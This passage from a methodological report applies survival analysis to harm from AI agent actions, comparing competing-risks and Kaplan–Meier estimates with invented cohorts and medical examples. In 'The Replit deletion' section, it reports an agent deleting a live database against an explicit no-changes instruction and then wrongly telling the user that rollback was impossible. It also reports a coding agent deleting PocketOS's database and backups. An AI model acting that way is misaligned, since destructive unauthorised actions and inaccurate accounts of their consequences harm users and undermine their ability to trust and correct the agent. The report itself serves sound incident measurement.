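Harm may still be discoverable after the changed system is retired. If an agent entered wrong salaries in an old payroll database, the company may already have paid them or copied them to the new database. The analyst should follow the wrong figures wherever they went and censor the action when nobody is watching those places. Retirement is a competing event only if the change had done no harm and could have no effect elsewhere, as with a display setting that nobody used before the system went offline.

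When logs expire, people may still notice damage but can no longer connect it to a particular action. If all logs expire after 90 days, the analyst ends the curve there, and the figures up to that day are the same whether expiry is treated as censoring or as a competing event. The choice matters when retention periods differ. In the invented cohort from the previous section, a clerk discovered harm from 2 per cent of the remaining actions at each of three monthly checks. If the logs for half the actions had expired just after the first check, the clerk would have discovered harm from 3.9 per cent of all actions by day 90. Someone planning the clerk's workload needs that figure, which treats expiry as a competing event. Treating expiry as censoring would give 5.9 per cent, which estimates what the clerk would have discovered if all the logs had lasted.

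Harm can still be discovered after backups expire. According to its *Data recovery* page, Replit, whose AI agent builds software for customers, keeps the restore history of live databases for 7 or 28 days, depending on the customer's plan. After that, the action remains at risk of discovery, but a restore from that history can no longer remove it from the risk set. The same page cautions that restoring a database does not restore the app's code, or the reverse, so if the agent changed both, rolling back only one undoes only part of the change.

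The analysis date is the easiest of these endings to treat, provided that nobody chose it in response to the results. Bouke requires the study's design to fix the limit in advance, so that it doesn't depend on what the agent has done. A company that stops collecting data early because complaints are rising does not meet this condition.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had told it not to change anything without permission. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

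The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback could not restore it. Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post included in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback would reverse database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on rollbacks.

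Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). Neither Fortune nor SaaStr describes anyone checking the restored records against the originals, so we cannot tell whether every record came back.

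In a survival dataset, this case counts as a discovery, because Lemkin knew the data was gone before anyone restored it, and the rollback was a response. A coder who looked only at how the episode ended would enter a competing event and remove a well-documented harm from the count. The rollback belongs in a separate field for estimating residual harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) still describes the case as real data loss, because it records whether a real party suffered a consequence, even if the damage was later repaired.

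Restoring a database can also leave other harm in place. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page says that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent reportedly deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, whose customers include car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the hosting company, Railway, at first seemed unable to recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of chaos. This disruption is residual harm because restoring the data did not undo it.

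The first reports about recovery were too pessimistic in both cases. Coders should wait until someone has confirmed the state of the data rather than rely on the agent's claims about it.

### Order of events and ties

A complete rollback prevents discovery, but discovery often prompts a rollback. Kim calls this kind of one-way relation *semi-competing risks*. How a case is coded therefore depends on whether the rollback came before discovery and whether it was complete.

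| What the records show | Code |
|---|---|
| Someone discovers harm, then rolls the action back | Discovery, on the date of recognition |
| Someone rolls the action back on suspicion, then finds that it had already done harm | Discovery, on the date of that finding |
| A complete rollback, with no harm before it | Competing event, on the date the restoration took effect |
| A rollback, then discovery of harm that it did not undo | Discovery, on its own date |
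| Follow-up ends, then someone happens to report harm | Right censoring, when follow-up ended |
| Discovery and rollback on the same day | Discovery |
| Discovery and the end of follow-up on the same day | Discovery |
| Complete rollback and the end of follow-up on the same day | Competing event |

Someone can spot a mistake without discovering harm. If an engineer notices a wrong bank account number and corrects it before any payment goes out, the correction prevents the harm and is therefore a competing event. If one payment has already gone out, the correction is only partial, and discovery happens when someone recognises that the payment went to the wrong account.

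Including reports that arrive after follow-up has ended would add late harms without adding the late periods in which nothing happened. If a former customer phones a year after closing an account, the analyst can record the call in the notes, but should include it in the estimate only if the company followed all its former customers for that year.

Harm sometimes comes to light after a supposedly complete rollback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff reversed 200 wrong price changes and coded them all as competing events. Three months later, customers who bought at the wrong price complain about 6 of the changes. If the analyst recodes only those 6, the other 194 still count as harmless, although some of them may also have led to sales at the wrong price that nobody has noticed yet. The analyst should recode all 200 as partial rollbacks, except where sales records show that nobody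 bought at the wrong price.

Many logs give dates without times, so discovery and rollback often share a date and their order is unclear. These cases are coded as discoveries in either order, because a rollback that left harm to discover cannot have been complete. Lemkin's case is a discovery under either reported date for the rollback. LatestLY's copies of his posts date both the deletion report and the successful rollback to 18 July, whereas the article in the AI Incident Database dates the rollback post to 19 July.

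When follow-up ends on the same day as a discovery, the analyst should record the discovery rather than the end of follow-up, as in Kaplan and Meier's rule for losses. The same applies to a complete rollback, because it too happened while the action was still under observation. If closing an account automatically resets its settings, and the reset removes every effect of the action before any harm occurs, the analyst should code the closure as a complete rollback.

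An action and its ending can also fall on the same date. A change that engineers reverse after ten minutes has a duration of zero days, and some statistical programs drop such records. Recording times as well as dates avoids this. If only dates are available, the analyst can enter half a day for every same-day ending, whether it is a discovery or a rollback.

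## How is the cumulative incidence of discovered harm calculated?

The cumulative incidence of discovered harm is a sum with one term for each time at which people discovered harm. Each term is the probability that an action had no event before that time, multiplied by the hazard of discovery at that time. Complete rollbacks are competing events, so they reduce the probability that an action had no earlier event.

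The standard method is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. In *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations*, Aalen and Johansen (1978) extended the Kaplan–Meier estimator to subjects that can move between several states, such as healthy, ill and dead. Agent actions require only a simple case, which Aalen had already studied in 1973. Every action starts in the state "no event so far" and can leave it once, either when someone discovers harm or when the action is completely rolled back.

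### The calculation in two steps

The estimator is

F̂(t) = Σ Ŝ(tᵢ−) × dᵢ / nᵢ, taken over all discovery times tᵢ up to t

As before, dᵢ is the number of discoveries at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number of actions at risk just before it. Ŝ(tᵢ−) is the estimated probability that an action had no event of any kind before tᵢ.

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) divides the calculation into two steps. The analyst first calculates a Kaplan–Meier curve, Ŝ, in which discoveries and rollbacks both count as events, so only the end of follow-up counts as censoring. The analyst then multiplies Ŝ by the hazard of discovery at each discovery time and adds up the products. Using rollbacks instead of discoveries in the second step gives the cumulative incidence of rollback. The two cumulative incidences add up to the probability of either event,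 because each action has only one first event.

Mistakes happen in the first step. If the analyst counts only discoveries as events when calculating Ŝ, the sum in the second step equals one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate for discovery. The two methods use the same hazards of discovery and differ only in the probability that multiplies those hazards.

We can see how much this matters by changing why some actions left the invented cohort of 1,000. Engineers now completely roll back 180 actions on day 30, 126 on day 60 and 90 on day 90. The other departures, 100 after the first check and 60 after the second, still happen because follow-up ended at the analysis date. The numbers at risk and the numbers of discoveries stay the same.

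| Days since execution | At risk | Discoveries | Complete rollbacks | Follow-up ends | No event before this day | Added to discovery | Added to rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 | 20 | 180 | 100 | 1 | 2.00% | 18.00% |
| 60 | 700 | 14 | 126 | 60 | 0.8 | 1.60% | 14.40% |
| 90 | 500 | 10 | 90 | | 0.64 | 1.28% | 11.52% |
| Total | | 44 | 396 | 160 | | 4.88% | 43.92% |

On each of the three days, the hazard of discovery is 2 per cent and the hazard of rollback is 18 per cent, so 80 per cent of the actions at risk have no event. The event-free probability falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512. The clerk finds harm in 2 per cent of the actions at risk each day, but fewer of the original actions remain at risk, so each check adds less to the cumulative incidence than the one before.

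By day 90, the cumulative incidence is 4.88 per cent for discovery and 43.92 per cent for rollback. These sum to 48.8 per cent, which is consistent with the 51.2 per cent of actions that have neither event. If the company followed 1,000 such actions for 90 days, it could expect to discover harm from about 49, roll back about 439 before anyone discovered harm, and see neither event for the other 512.

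### Why simpler calculations give the wrong figure

Coding the 396 rollbacks as censoring gives 5.88 per cent, the same as when nobody rolled anything back, because the Kaplan–Meier formula uses only the discoveries and the numbers at risk, and neither has changed.

Efron's redistribution of weight explains the extra percentage point. The Kaplan–Meier method redistributes the weight of every action that engineers roll back or whose follow-up ends, so each discovery counted as 1.4 on day 60 and 1.92 on day 90. The Aalen–Johansen method redistributes only the weight of actions whose follow-up ended. On day 30, it divides the weight of the 800 actions that had no event among the 700 still followed, so each discovery on day 60 counts as 800/700, or 1.14. By day 90, each counts as 1.28. The 44 discoveries then represent 48.8 in 1,000 instead of 58.8. The Kaplan–Meier calculation attributes the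 other ten discoveries to actions that engineers had already rolled back.

Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, writes the difference between the two estimates as a sum:

Difference = Σ [Ŝ_KM(tᵢ−) − Ŝ(tᵢ−)] × dᵢ / nᵢ

Here Ŝ_KM is the Kaplan–Meier curve that treats rollbacks as censoring. In the cohort, the bracket is zero on day 30, 0.98 − 0.80 on day 60 and 0.96 − 0.64 on day 90. Multiplying these values by the 2 per cent hazard gives 0, 0.36 and 0.64 percentage points, which add up to the difference of 1 percentage point. The bracket is never negative, because Ŝ falls with every event and Ŝ_KM falls only with discoveries. Coding competing events as censoring can therefore raise the estimate of cumulative incidence but never lower it.

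The mistake is also common outside medicine. According to *The C-index illusion* (2026), credit risk analysts have long treated early repayment of a loan as censoring when estimating the risk of default, although a borrower who has repaid can no longer default.

The 5.88 per cent estimates the net risk, which is the probability of discovery if nobody rolled anything back. This assumes that the actions engineers rolled back would otherwise have had the same later chance of discovery as the others. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* defends the Kaplan–Meier figure for artificial hips on similar grounds. A patient deciding whether to have surgery may want to know how long the implant will last if they live long enough to need it. A health service planning its budget needs the cumulative incidence, because patients who have died will not need another operation. Likewise, a team that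 has to investigate harms from 1,000 actions should plan for 49 cases rather than 59.

Removing the rolled-back actions from the data, on the grounds that their outcome is unknown, gives a less accurate estimate than censoring them. It leaves 44 discoveries among 604 actions, or 7.3 per cent, because it removes 396 actions from the denominator but no discoveries from the numerator. An action that engineers rolled back on day 90 had already passed the checks on days 30 and 60, and removing it discards that evidence.

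The 7.3 per cent is also wrong as the probability of discovery among actions that nobody rolled back. That probability is 4.88/(100 − 43.92), or 8.7 per cent. The 7.3 per cent differs because the 604 actions used to calculate it include 160 with incomplete follow-up. Even the correct figure would be of little use for judging the agent. Nobody can tell at execution which actions will later be rolled back, and the figure would rise if engineers reversed more of the harmless actions, even if the number of discoveries stayed the same.

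The raw proportion, 44 in 1,000 or 4.4 per cent, is closest to the correct answer. It correctly includes the actions that engineers rolled back in the denominator, since these will never lead to a discovery. It is too low only because 160 actions have incomplete follow-up. If every action had complete follow-up, the raw proportion would equal the Aalen–Johansen estimate, which would itself equal the Kaplan–Meier estimate if there were no competing events.

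### How the gap grows with time

In the cohort, both hazards stay the same from month to month. This allows a shortcut. Let *a* be the monthly hazard of discovery and *b* the monthly hazard of rollback. The probability of no event falls by the factor 1 − a − b each month, so the terms of the Aalen–Johansen sum form a geometric series. After m months,

Cumulative incidence of discovery = a / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᵐ]

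One minus Kaplan–Meier = 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

The first factor, a/(a + b), is the share of events that are discoveries, here 2 in 20. The bracketed term is the probability of any event. The second formula does not contain *b*, so it gives the same result whether engineers roll back nothing or almost everything.

Suppose the invented hazards continue at 2 and 18 per cent a month.

| Months since execution | Cumulative incidence of discovery | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
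|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 7.4% | 11.4% |
| 12 | 9.3% | 21.5% |
| 24 | 10.0% | 38.4% |
| No limit | 10% | 100% |

By month 12, only 7 per cent of the actions have had no event, so the cumulative incidence is close to its limit of 10 per cent. The Kaplan–Meier figure keeps rising towards 100 per cent. It would apply only if every action stayed in place until someone discovered harm from it.

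Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, give the formulas for events that can happen at any moment, rather than at monthly checks:

Cumulative incidence of discovery = a / (a + b) × [1 − exp(−(a + b)t)]

One minus Kaplan–Meier = 1 − exp(−at)

With rates of 0.02 and 0.18 a month, these formulas give 9.1 and 21.3 per cent after a year, slightly less than the monthly version gives. An analyst estimates each rate by dividing the number of events of that kind by the total time all the actions spent at risk.

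The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast for real agents. Since most actions are harmless, the hazard of discovery would normally fall once people had found the easily noticed harms. Espuny-Pujol's sum shows that the gap between the two estimates grows only when someone discovers harm. If the clerk found nothing after day 90, the gap would stay at 1 percentage point, even if engineers kept rolling back actions for years.

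### Dialysis patients and side effects

*Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* (Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues, 2012) shows how large the error can be in real data. The study covered all 383 patients who started peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen to filter the blood, at a hospital in Lille between January 1992 and July 2007. A patient could leave this treatment by dying, transferring to haemodialysis (in which a machine filters the blood) or receiving a transplant. The researchers estimated the probability of each outcome twice. In the Kaplan–Meier version, they treated the other two outcomes as censoring.

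| Outcome within five years | Observed patients | Kaplan–Meier | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death during peritoneal dialysis | 107 | 50% | 30% |
| Transfer to haemodialysis | 109 | 59% | 32% |
| Transplant | 91 | 39% | 26% |
| Sum | 307 | 148% | 88% |

Only one of the three outcomes can come first, so their probabilities cannot add up to 148 per cent. The cumulative incidences add up to 88 per cent, and the remaining 12 per cent is the estimated probability of still being on peritoneal dialysis after five years.

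The raw counts show that the Kaplan–Meier figures are too high. Another 37 patients were still on the treatment at five years, and follow-up of the other 39 had ended early. Even if all 39 had died during peritoneal dialysis within the five years, deaths would have come to 146 of 383, or 38 per cent, well below the Kaplan–Meier figure of 50 per cent. By the same calculation, the proportions who transferred or received a transplant could not have exceeded 39 and 34 per cent, and the Kaplan–Meier figures for both are higher than that.

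The error will rarely be this obvious in data on agents. In the invented cohort, the Kaplan–Meier estimates are 5.9 per cent for discovery and 44.9 per cent for rollback, a believable total of 50.7 per cent. The raw counts do not help much either, because follow-up of 160 actions ended early and the share with a discovery could be anywhere from 4.4 to 20.4 per cent.

Beuscart and colleagues also simulated two dialysis centres whose patients had identical survival times. Only one centre offered transplants, and the cumulative incidence of death on dialysis was lower there because some patients received a transplant before they would have died. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was higher there because transplants went mainly to healthier patients. They conclude that nobody should interpret the cumulative incidence of one event without those of the competing events. For agents, a low cumulative incidence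 of discovered harm could mean that the agent makes few harmful changes or that engineers reverse most of its changes before anyone checks them for harm. Reporting the cumulative incidence of rollback as well helps readers distinguish these cases.

Drug trials provide broader evidence, and the side effects they record are closer to harm from agents. Stegherr and colleagues compared estimators on 186 types of adverse event in 17 randomised trials. One minus Kaplan–Meier was on average about 1.2 times the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* that it was five times as high in the worst case. The raw proportion was too low by less than 5 per cent on average, but by up to a factor of three in individual cases. Such errors can change how regulators describe a drug. Of 86 side effects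 that were "common" by the Aalen–Johansen estimate (affecting between 1 and 10 per cent of patients), 14 were "very common" by one minus Kaplan–Meier.

These trials used a broader definition of a competing event than this report uses for agents. If a patient stopped treatment for a reason related to the disease or to safety, and the trial then stopped recording side effects, the researchers counted this as a competing event, even though a side effect could still have occurred. Rufibach and colleagues report that the results were similar when they counted only death as a competing event.

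### When the gap is negligible

The two estimates are identical if there are no competing events, or if every competing event comes after the last discovery. Espuny-Pujol shows why the order matters using two hypothetical groups of 100 patients, adapted from work by Pepe and Mori. In both groups, 30 patients relapse and 40 die without a relapse. In one group, all the relapses come first, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of relapse is the correct 30 per cent. In the other, all the deaths come first, and the estimate is 50 per cent because the 30 relapses occur among only 60 remaining patients.

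Rollbacks of agent actions may often happen before most harm would be discovered. An engineer who restores last night's backup reverses changes that are at most a day old, whereas a customer may not notice a wrong bill for a month. For the same total number of rollbacks, the Kaplan–Meier estimate will exceed the cumulative incidence of discovery by more if the company rolls back its agent's actions sooner.

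Some of the cases that would have had the event by time t if nothing had intervened have a competing event first. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) prove in *Competing Risks* that the proportion of such cases that do so equals the overstatement as a share of the net risk. In the invented cohort, this is 1 point out of 5.88, or 17 per cent.

When discoveries are rare and rollbacks do not target harmful actions, the proportion of discoveries that rollbacks pre-empt cannot be much larger than the proportion of all actions that engineers roll back by the same date. If engineers roll back 5 per cent of actions within 90 days, the Kaplan–Meier estimate for day 90 will be at most about 5 per cent too high, for example 1.05 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If they roll back 30 per cent, the estimate could be up to 43 per cent too high, because in the worst case each remaining action counts as 1/0.7,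 or about 1.43, actions.

A gap that is negligible at first can grow, as it does in data on hip replacements. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* reports on 84,843 operations in Denmark, with the patient's death as the competing event.

| Time since operation | Patients who had died | Implant failure, Kaplan–Meier | Implant failure, cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11.4% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
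| 10 years | 18.4% | 8.5% | 7.2% |

The guidelines leave open whether either difference is clinically important. In *Influence of Competing Risks on Estimates of Recurrence Risk*, Saleh, Nadler and colleagues (2020) found a similar trend in published breast cancer meta-analyses, with an average relative difference of 2.2 per cent in the first years of follow-up and 18.9 per cent beyond ten years. They did not have the patients' records, so they used a statistical model to predict the cumulative incidences from the published curves and event counts.

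Several rules of thumb exist for deciding when the gap matters. Saleh and colleagues use a relative difference of 10 per cent as the threshold, but add that a difference of that size may be unimportant when the risk is low. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis if competing events are at least as numerous as the events of interest, or if they exceed 10 per cent.

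Because discoveries are so rare for agents, the ratio of rollbacks to discoveries would be a poor guide to how much Kaplan–Meier overestimates the cumulative incidence. Suppose, in an invented log, that 10,000 actions all have 90 days of follow-up, during which engineers completely roll back 100 and people discover harm from 10. Rollbacks outnumber discoveries by ten to one. Yet even if all the rollbacks came before any discovery, Kaplan–Meier would give 10 in 9,900, or 0.101 per cent, instead of 0.100 per cent. The difference is small because engineers roll back only 1 per cent of all the actions.

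In two of the six medical datasets that Espuny-Pujol analysed, competing events made up about 40 per cent of all events, but the gap was 7.7 percentage points in a study of leukaemia and only 0.4 in a study of liver disease. He uses the contrast to show that the frequency of competing events is not enough to predict the gap, and he explains such differences mainly by the order of events. But the order was nearly the same in these two studies. A likelier reason is that follow-up ended without any event for 89 per cent of the liver patients, compared with 42 per cent of the leukaemia patients, so few liver patients had a competing event.

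An analyst with the full log can calculate both estimates with little extra work, so they don't need these rules. The rules are more useful to someone reading a report that gives only a Kaplan–Meier figure. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* recommends that such reports at least state the number and type of censored observations, which would show readers how many were rollbacks.

### Confidence intervals

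Aalen and Johansen proved that, as the number of observations grows, the error of their estimator approaches a normal distribution. This justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The standard error needs a different formula from Greenwood's, because the estimate depends both on how many harms people discovered and on how many actions remained in which they could still discover harm.

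One way to understand the formula is to give each action at risk a value at each check: 1 if the clerk discovers harm, 0 if engineers roll the action back, and otherwise the action's remaining chance of a discovery by day 90. In the invented cohort, that chance is 3.6 per cent after the first check, 2 per cent after the second and zero after the third. For each check, the analyst calculates the variance of these values, divides it by the number at risk and multiplies it by the square of the event-free probability before the check.

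The three results are 0.0000187, 0.0000174 and 0.0000161. The square root of their sum is 0.0072, so the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points and the interval is 3.5 to 6.3 per cent. Applying the log(−log) transformation described earlier to one minus the cumulative incidence gives an interval of 3.6 to 6.5 per cent. The standard error is about 15 per cent of the estimate, almost the same proportion as for Kaplan–Meier, because both methods use the same 44 discoveries.

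Espuny-Pujol argues that the gap between the two estimates has the same variance as the Aalen–Johansen estimate, which for the cohort would mean a gap of 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.7. But the proof treats the sample's Kaplan–Meier curve as fixed and considers only the error in the cumulative incidence. In a new sample of actions, both estimates would change, and they would tend to rise and fall together because they use the same discoveries. Allowing for this reduces the standard error of the gap to about 0.2 points.

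Rufibach and colleagues handle this dependence by bootstrapping. For agents, the analyst would calculate both estimates from each resample and measure how much the difference between them varies across resamples.

Rollbacks make it more important to resample whole accounts or other groups of linked actions, because restoring one database can reverse hundreds of actions. If the cohort's 180 rollbacks on day 30 all came from a single restore, the event-free probability of 0.8 would depend largely on one engineer's decision. The formula above would then understate the uncertainty, because it assumes 180 separate events.

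## When does censoring a competing event understate harm?

Censoring a competing event understates harm when the actions that leave follow-up are more likely to be harmful than those that stay. As the previous section showed, the resulting estimate is never below the cumulative incidence of discovery, but it can be far below both the net risk and the share of actions that did harm.

### Rollbacks that target harmful actions

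In an invented example, an agent executes 1,000 actions. Unless engineers step in, 100 of them will cause harm that someone discovers within 90 days. In the first week, before any harm occurs, the engineers completely roll back 80 of those 100 and nothing else. People later discover harm from the other 20.

The cumulative incidence of discovery is 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. The net risk, which is the risk if the engineers had not intervened, is 10 per cent. Coding the rollbacks as censoring gives 20 in 920, or 2.2 per cent, which is slightly more than the cumulative incidence but less than a quarter of the net risk.

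Using the Kaplan–Meier method here amounts to assuming that the 80 actions would have led to discoveries at the same rate as the remaining 920, which means fewer than 2 of the 80, when in fact all 80 would have. If the engineers had picked 80 actions at random, they would have removed about 8 harmful ones and left 92 among the other 920, and the estimate would have been the correct 10 per cent.

Engineers rarely service parts at random. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, points out that a crew servicing machine parts before they fail probably knows something about a part's condition and acts on it. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, write that "it would be a poor engineer who preventively maintains independently of the component lifetime".

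They also analyse a quality check that removes every machine that would have failed before a certain age. Suppose that machines last one year on average, with the same failure rate at every age, and that the cutoff is one year. The check removes 63 per cent of the machines, and none of the rest fails in the first year. An analyst who censored the rejected machines would conclude that the design never fails in its first year.

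### Accounts that close after harm

In another invented example, an agent changes the billing settings of 1,000 customers, once each, harming 100 of them. In the first month, 50 harmed and 50 unharmed customers close their accounts, and the company stops checking those accounts. It later discovers the harm to the 50 harmed customers who stayed.

Censoring the closures gives 50 in 900, or 5.6 per cent, and counting them as competing events gives a cumulative incidence of 5 per cent. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but both understate the share of customers the agent harmed, which was 10 per cent. The 5 per cent does correctly describe how many cases the company had to handle. The classification given earlier treats such closures as right censoring, but that does not make the censoring independent.

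In medical records, harm and departure can be linked. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who move to another hospital because their treatment is not working. These patients are also more likely to stop the treatment, so the patients who stay do not represent them well.

Sometimes the event being studied ends the record. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared the health records of lung cancer patients with a fuller source of death dates. Among patients whose deaths were missing from the health records, 39 per cent had died within a month of their last recorded activity and 74 per cent within four months. A company could make a similar check by plotting account closures against the date of the agent's last change. A cluster of closures soon after the changes would suggest that some customers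 left because of them, although some might have left over a change they disliked but that did them no harm.

### Harm as a hidden state

A model with a hidden state between execution and discovery can explain both examples. Every action starts with no harm done. It may then move to a state of undiscovered harm, and from there to discovery. A rollback or a closed account can also remove an action from either of the first two states.

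The log shows execution, discovery and departure, but not the move into undiscovered harm. An action that has done harm nobody has noticed looks the same as a harmless one, because both have "no event so far". The hazard of discovery is therefore a product:

Hazard of discovery = share of remaining actions with undiscovered harm × rate at which people discover such harm

In the closed-accounts example, the share of customers with undiscovered harm fell from 10 per cent before the closures to 5.6 per cent (50 of 900) afterwards. This lowered the hazard of discovery among the remaining accounts, although nobody had fixed anything. The targeted rollbacks lowered the hazard by stopping 80 actions from reaching the hidden state. In both examples, the Kaplan–Meier method applies the lower hazard to the actions that closures or rollbacks removed.

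The rollbacks prevented 80 harms, whereas the closures left 50 harmed customers whom the company never identified. An analyst who knew only that follow-up had ended early for some actions could not tell whether the missing harms had been prevented or overlooked.

Medical statisticians call this structure an illness-death model. *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* (Spreafico, Rueten-Budde and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 2,232 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer that can spread after surgery. Doctors look for secondary tumours only at scheduled visits, so if a patient dies after a clear scan, the doctors do not know whether the cancer had spread before death. Similarly, if an account closes three weeks after a clean audit, auditors do not know whether harm occurred in those three weeks.

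Models of this kind can allow for illness that developed after the last scan, partly because doctors keep following patients after a diagnosis and can see how much faster those patients die. A company could likewise measure how quickly customers leave after it discovers that it has harmed them. But those customers have probably received an apology or a refund, so how quickly they leave may be a poor guide to how quickly customers leave when the harm goes unnoticed.

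### Why the log cannot reveal the net risk

The log in the targeted-rollback example contains 80 rollbacks, 20 discoveries and 900 actions with no event. At least three accounts of what would have happened without the rollbacks fit this log perfectly.

| Assumption about the 80 rolled-back actions | Further discoveries without rollback | Net risk |
|---|---|---|
| None would have led to a discovery | 0 | 2.0% |
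| They had the same risk as the other 920 | 1.7 | 2.2% |
| All would have led to a discovery | 80 | 10.0% |

More data of the same kind would not help. With a million actions in the same proportions, the analyst could estimate the hazards of discovery and rollback very precisely, but the three assumptions would still give the same three answers.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved this in general. For agents, each action has two potential times: how long discovery would take if nobody rolled the action back, and how long rollback would take if nobody discovered harm. The log records whichever is shorter. If we knew the joint distribution of the two times, we could calculate what the log would show, but we can't work backward from the log, because many joint distributions produce the same one. There is always one in which the two times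 are independent, as Kaplan and Meier had already noted for losses.

One minus the Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the net risk under that independent distribution, even if the times are not independent. A good fit is therefore guaranteed and is not evidence of independence. Tsiatis remarks that researchers often assumed independence and were satisfied when their model agreed with the data.

Tsiatis illustrates the possible error with a formula for the probability that one potential time exceeds t₁ and the other exceeds t₂:

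P(T₁ > t₁, T₂ > t₂) = exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂)

Here T₁ can stand for the time to discovery and T₂ for the time to rollback. The true net risk of discovery by time t is 1 − exp(−λt), which does not depend on δ. An analyst who assumes the two times are independent gets 1 − exp(−λt − δt²/2). With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, two of the values Tsiatis uses, the true net risk at time 4 is 33 per cent, but the analyst gets 70 per cent.

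When δ is positive, censoring rollbacks overstates harm, because the actions that would stay in place longest are also the ones whose harm would be discovered soonest. This could happen if engineers found small, safe changes easiest to reverse and left complicated ones in place. The direction of the error therefore depends on which actions engineers tend to roll back, and it can't be determined from the log of event times.

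Kim calls the independence assumption "untestable and unjustifiable" for competing events in cancer studies. Additional information about each case can sometimes make the net risk identifiable, and *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions for this in two common types of regression model. But the analyst then has to trust that the chosen model is correct.

### How far the data can narrow it down

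The data still limit the net risk. Peterson published the general bounds in 1976, and Lindqvist gives them in a short form:

Cumulative incidence of discovery ≤ net risk ≤ probability of either event

The lower bound applies if none of the rolled-back actions would have led to a discovery by time t, and the upper bound applies if all of them would have.

In the rollback cohort from the previous section, the net risk by day 90 is therefore between 4.88 and 48.8 per cent. The upper figure includes even the actions that engineers rolled back on day 90. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 5.88 per cent is near the bottom of this range, so it could understate the net risk by much more than it could overstate it.

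These bounds still assume that the 160 actions whose follow-up ended early resembled the others. Without that assumption, the lowest possible figure is 4.4 per cent, which counts only the 44 discoveries in 1,000 actions. The highest is 60 per cent, which also counts all 396 rollbacks and all 160 actions whose follow-up ended early.

For targeted rollback, the bounds are 2 and 10 per cent, and the true value is at the upper bound. For closed accounts, the bounds are 5 and 15 per cent. Even a pessimistic analyst who used only the Kaplan–Meier figure and its confidence interval might not consider values as high as the upper bounds, because the interval measures chance variation and not the effect of a wrong assumption.

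An extra assumption about the shape of the curve can exclude some values. Lindqvist describes a result by Bedford and Meilijson for constant hazards. Suppose harm is discovered at a constant rate of 0.02 a month, rollbacks occur at a constant rate of 0.18 a month, and the discovery rate would still be constant without rollbacks. The discovery rate without rollbacks could then be anything from 0.02 to just under 0.20 a month, which means a net risk of 5.8 to 45.1 per cent after three months. Independence gives the lowest value in this range, so under these conditions, treating rollbacks as independent censoring is the most favourable assumption an analyst could make about the agent.

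Lindqvist also describes an assumption called *random signs censoring*. It applies if a part gives some warning before it fails, and the crew's chance of noticing the warning does not depend on when the part would have failed. For agents, this would mean that engineers catch the same share of slow-acting mistakes as of fast-acting ones. The discovered harms would then give a correct estimate of how long harms take to come to light, but not of how many harmful actions the engineers had reversed, because most actions are harmless and the log does not record which reversed actions were harmful.

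### Weighting by what predicts closure

An analyst may know something about the actions that left the risk set because of a competing event. In the closed-accounts example, the company might have recorded which customers had a failed payment after the agent's change.

| | Customers | Closed account | Stayed | Harm discovered among those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed payment | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
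| No failed payment | 840 | 20 | 820 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 50 |

Half of the customers with a failed payment left, so each one who stayed counts as two. The 50 discovered harms then represent 100 customers, which gives the correct estimate of 10 per cent.

This is the inverse probability of censoring weighting introduced earlier, but with a chance of leaving that can differ between customers and change over time. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes the usual procedure. The analyst first fits a logistic regression that predicts who will leave in each period, from both fixed characteristics and ones that change. The weight is then a product over the periods so far:

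Weight = ∏ 1 / (1 − p̂ₖ)

Here p̂ₖ is the predicted probability that a customer who has not already left will leave in period k. A customer who stayed through two months, with a 10 per cent chance of leaving in the first and 20 per cent in the second, would count as 1/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.39 customers.

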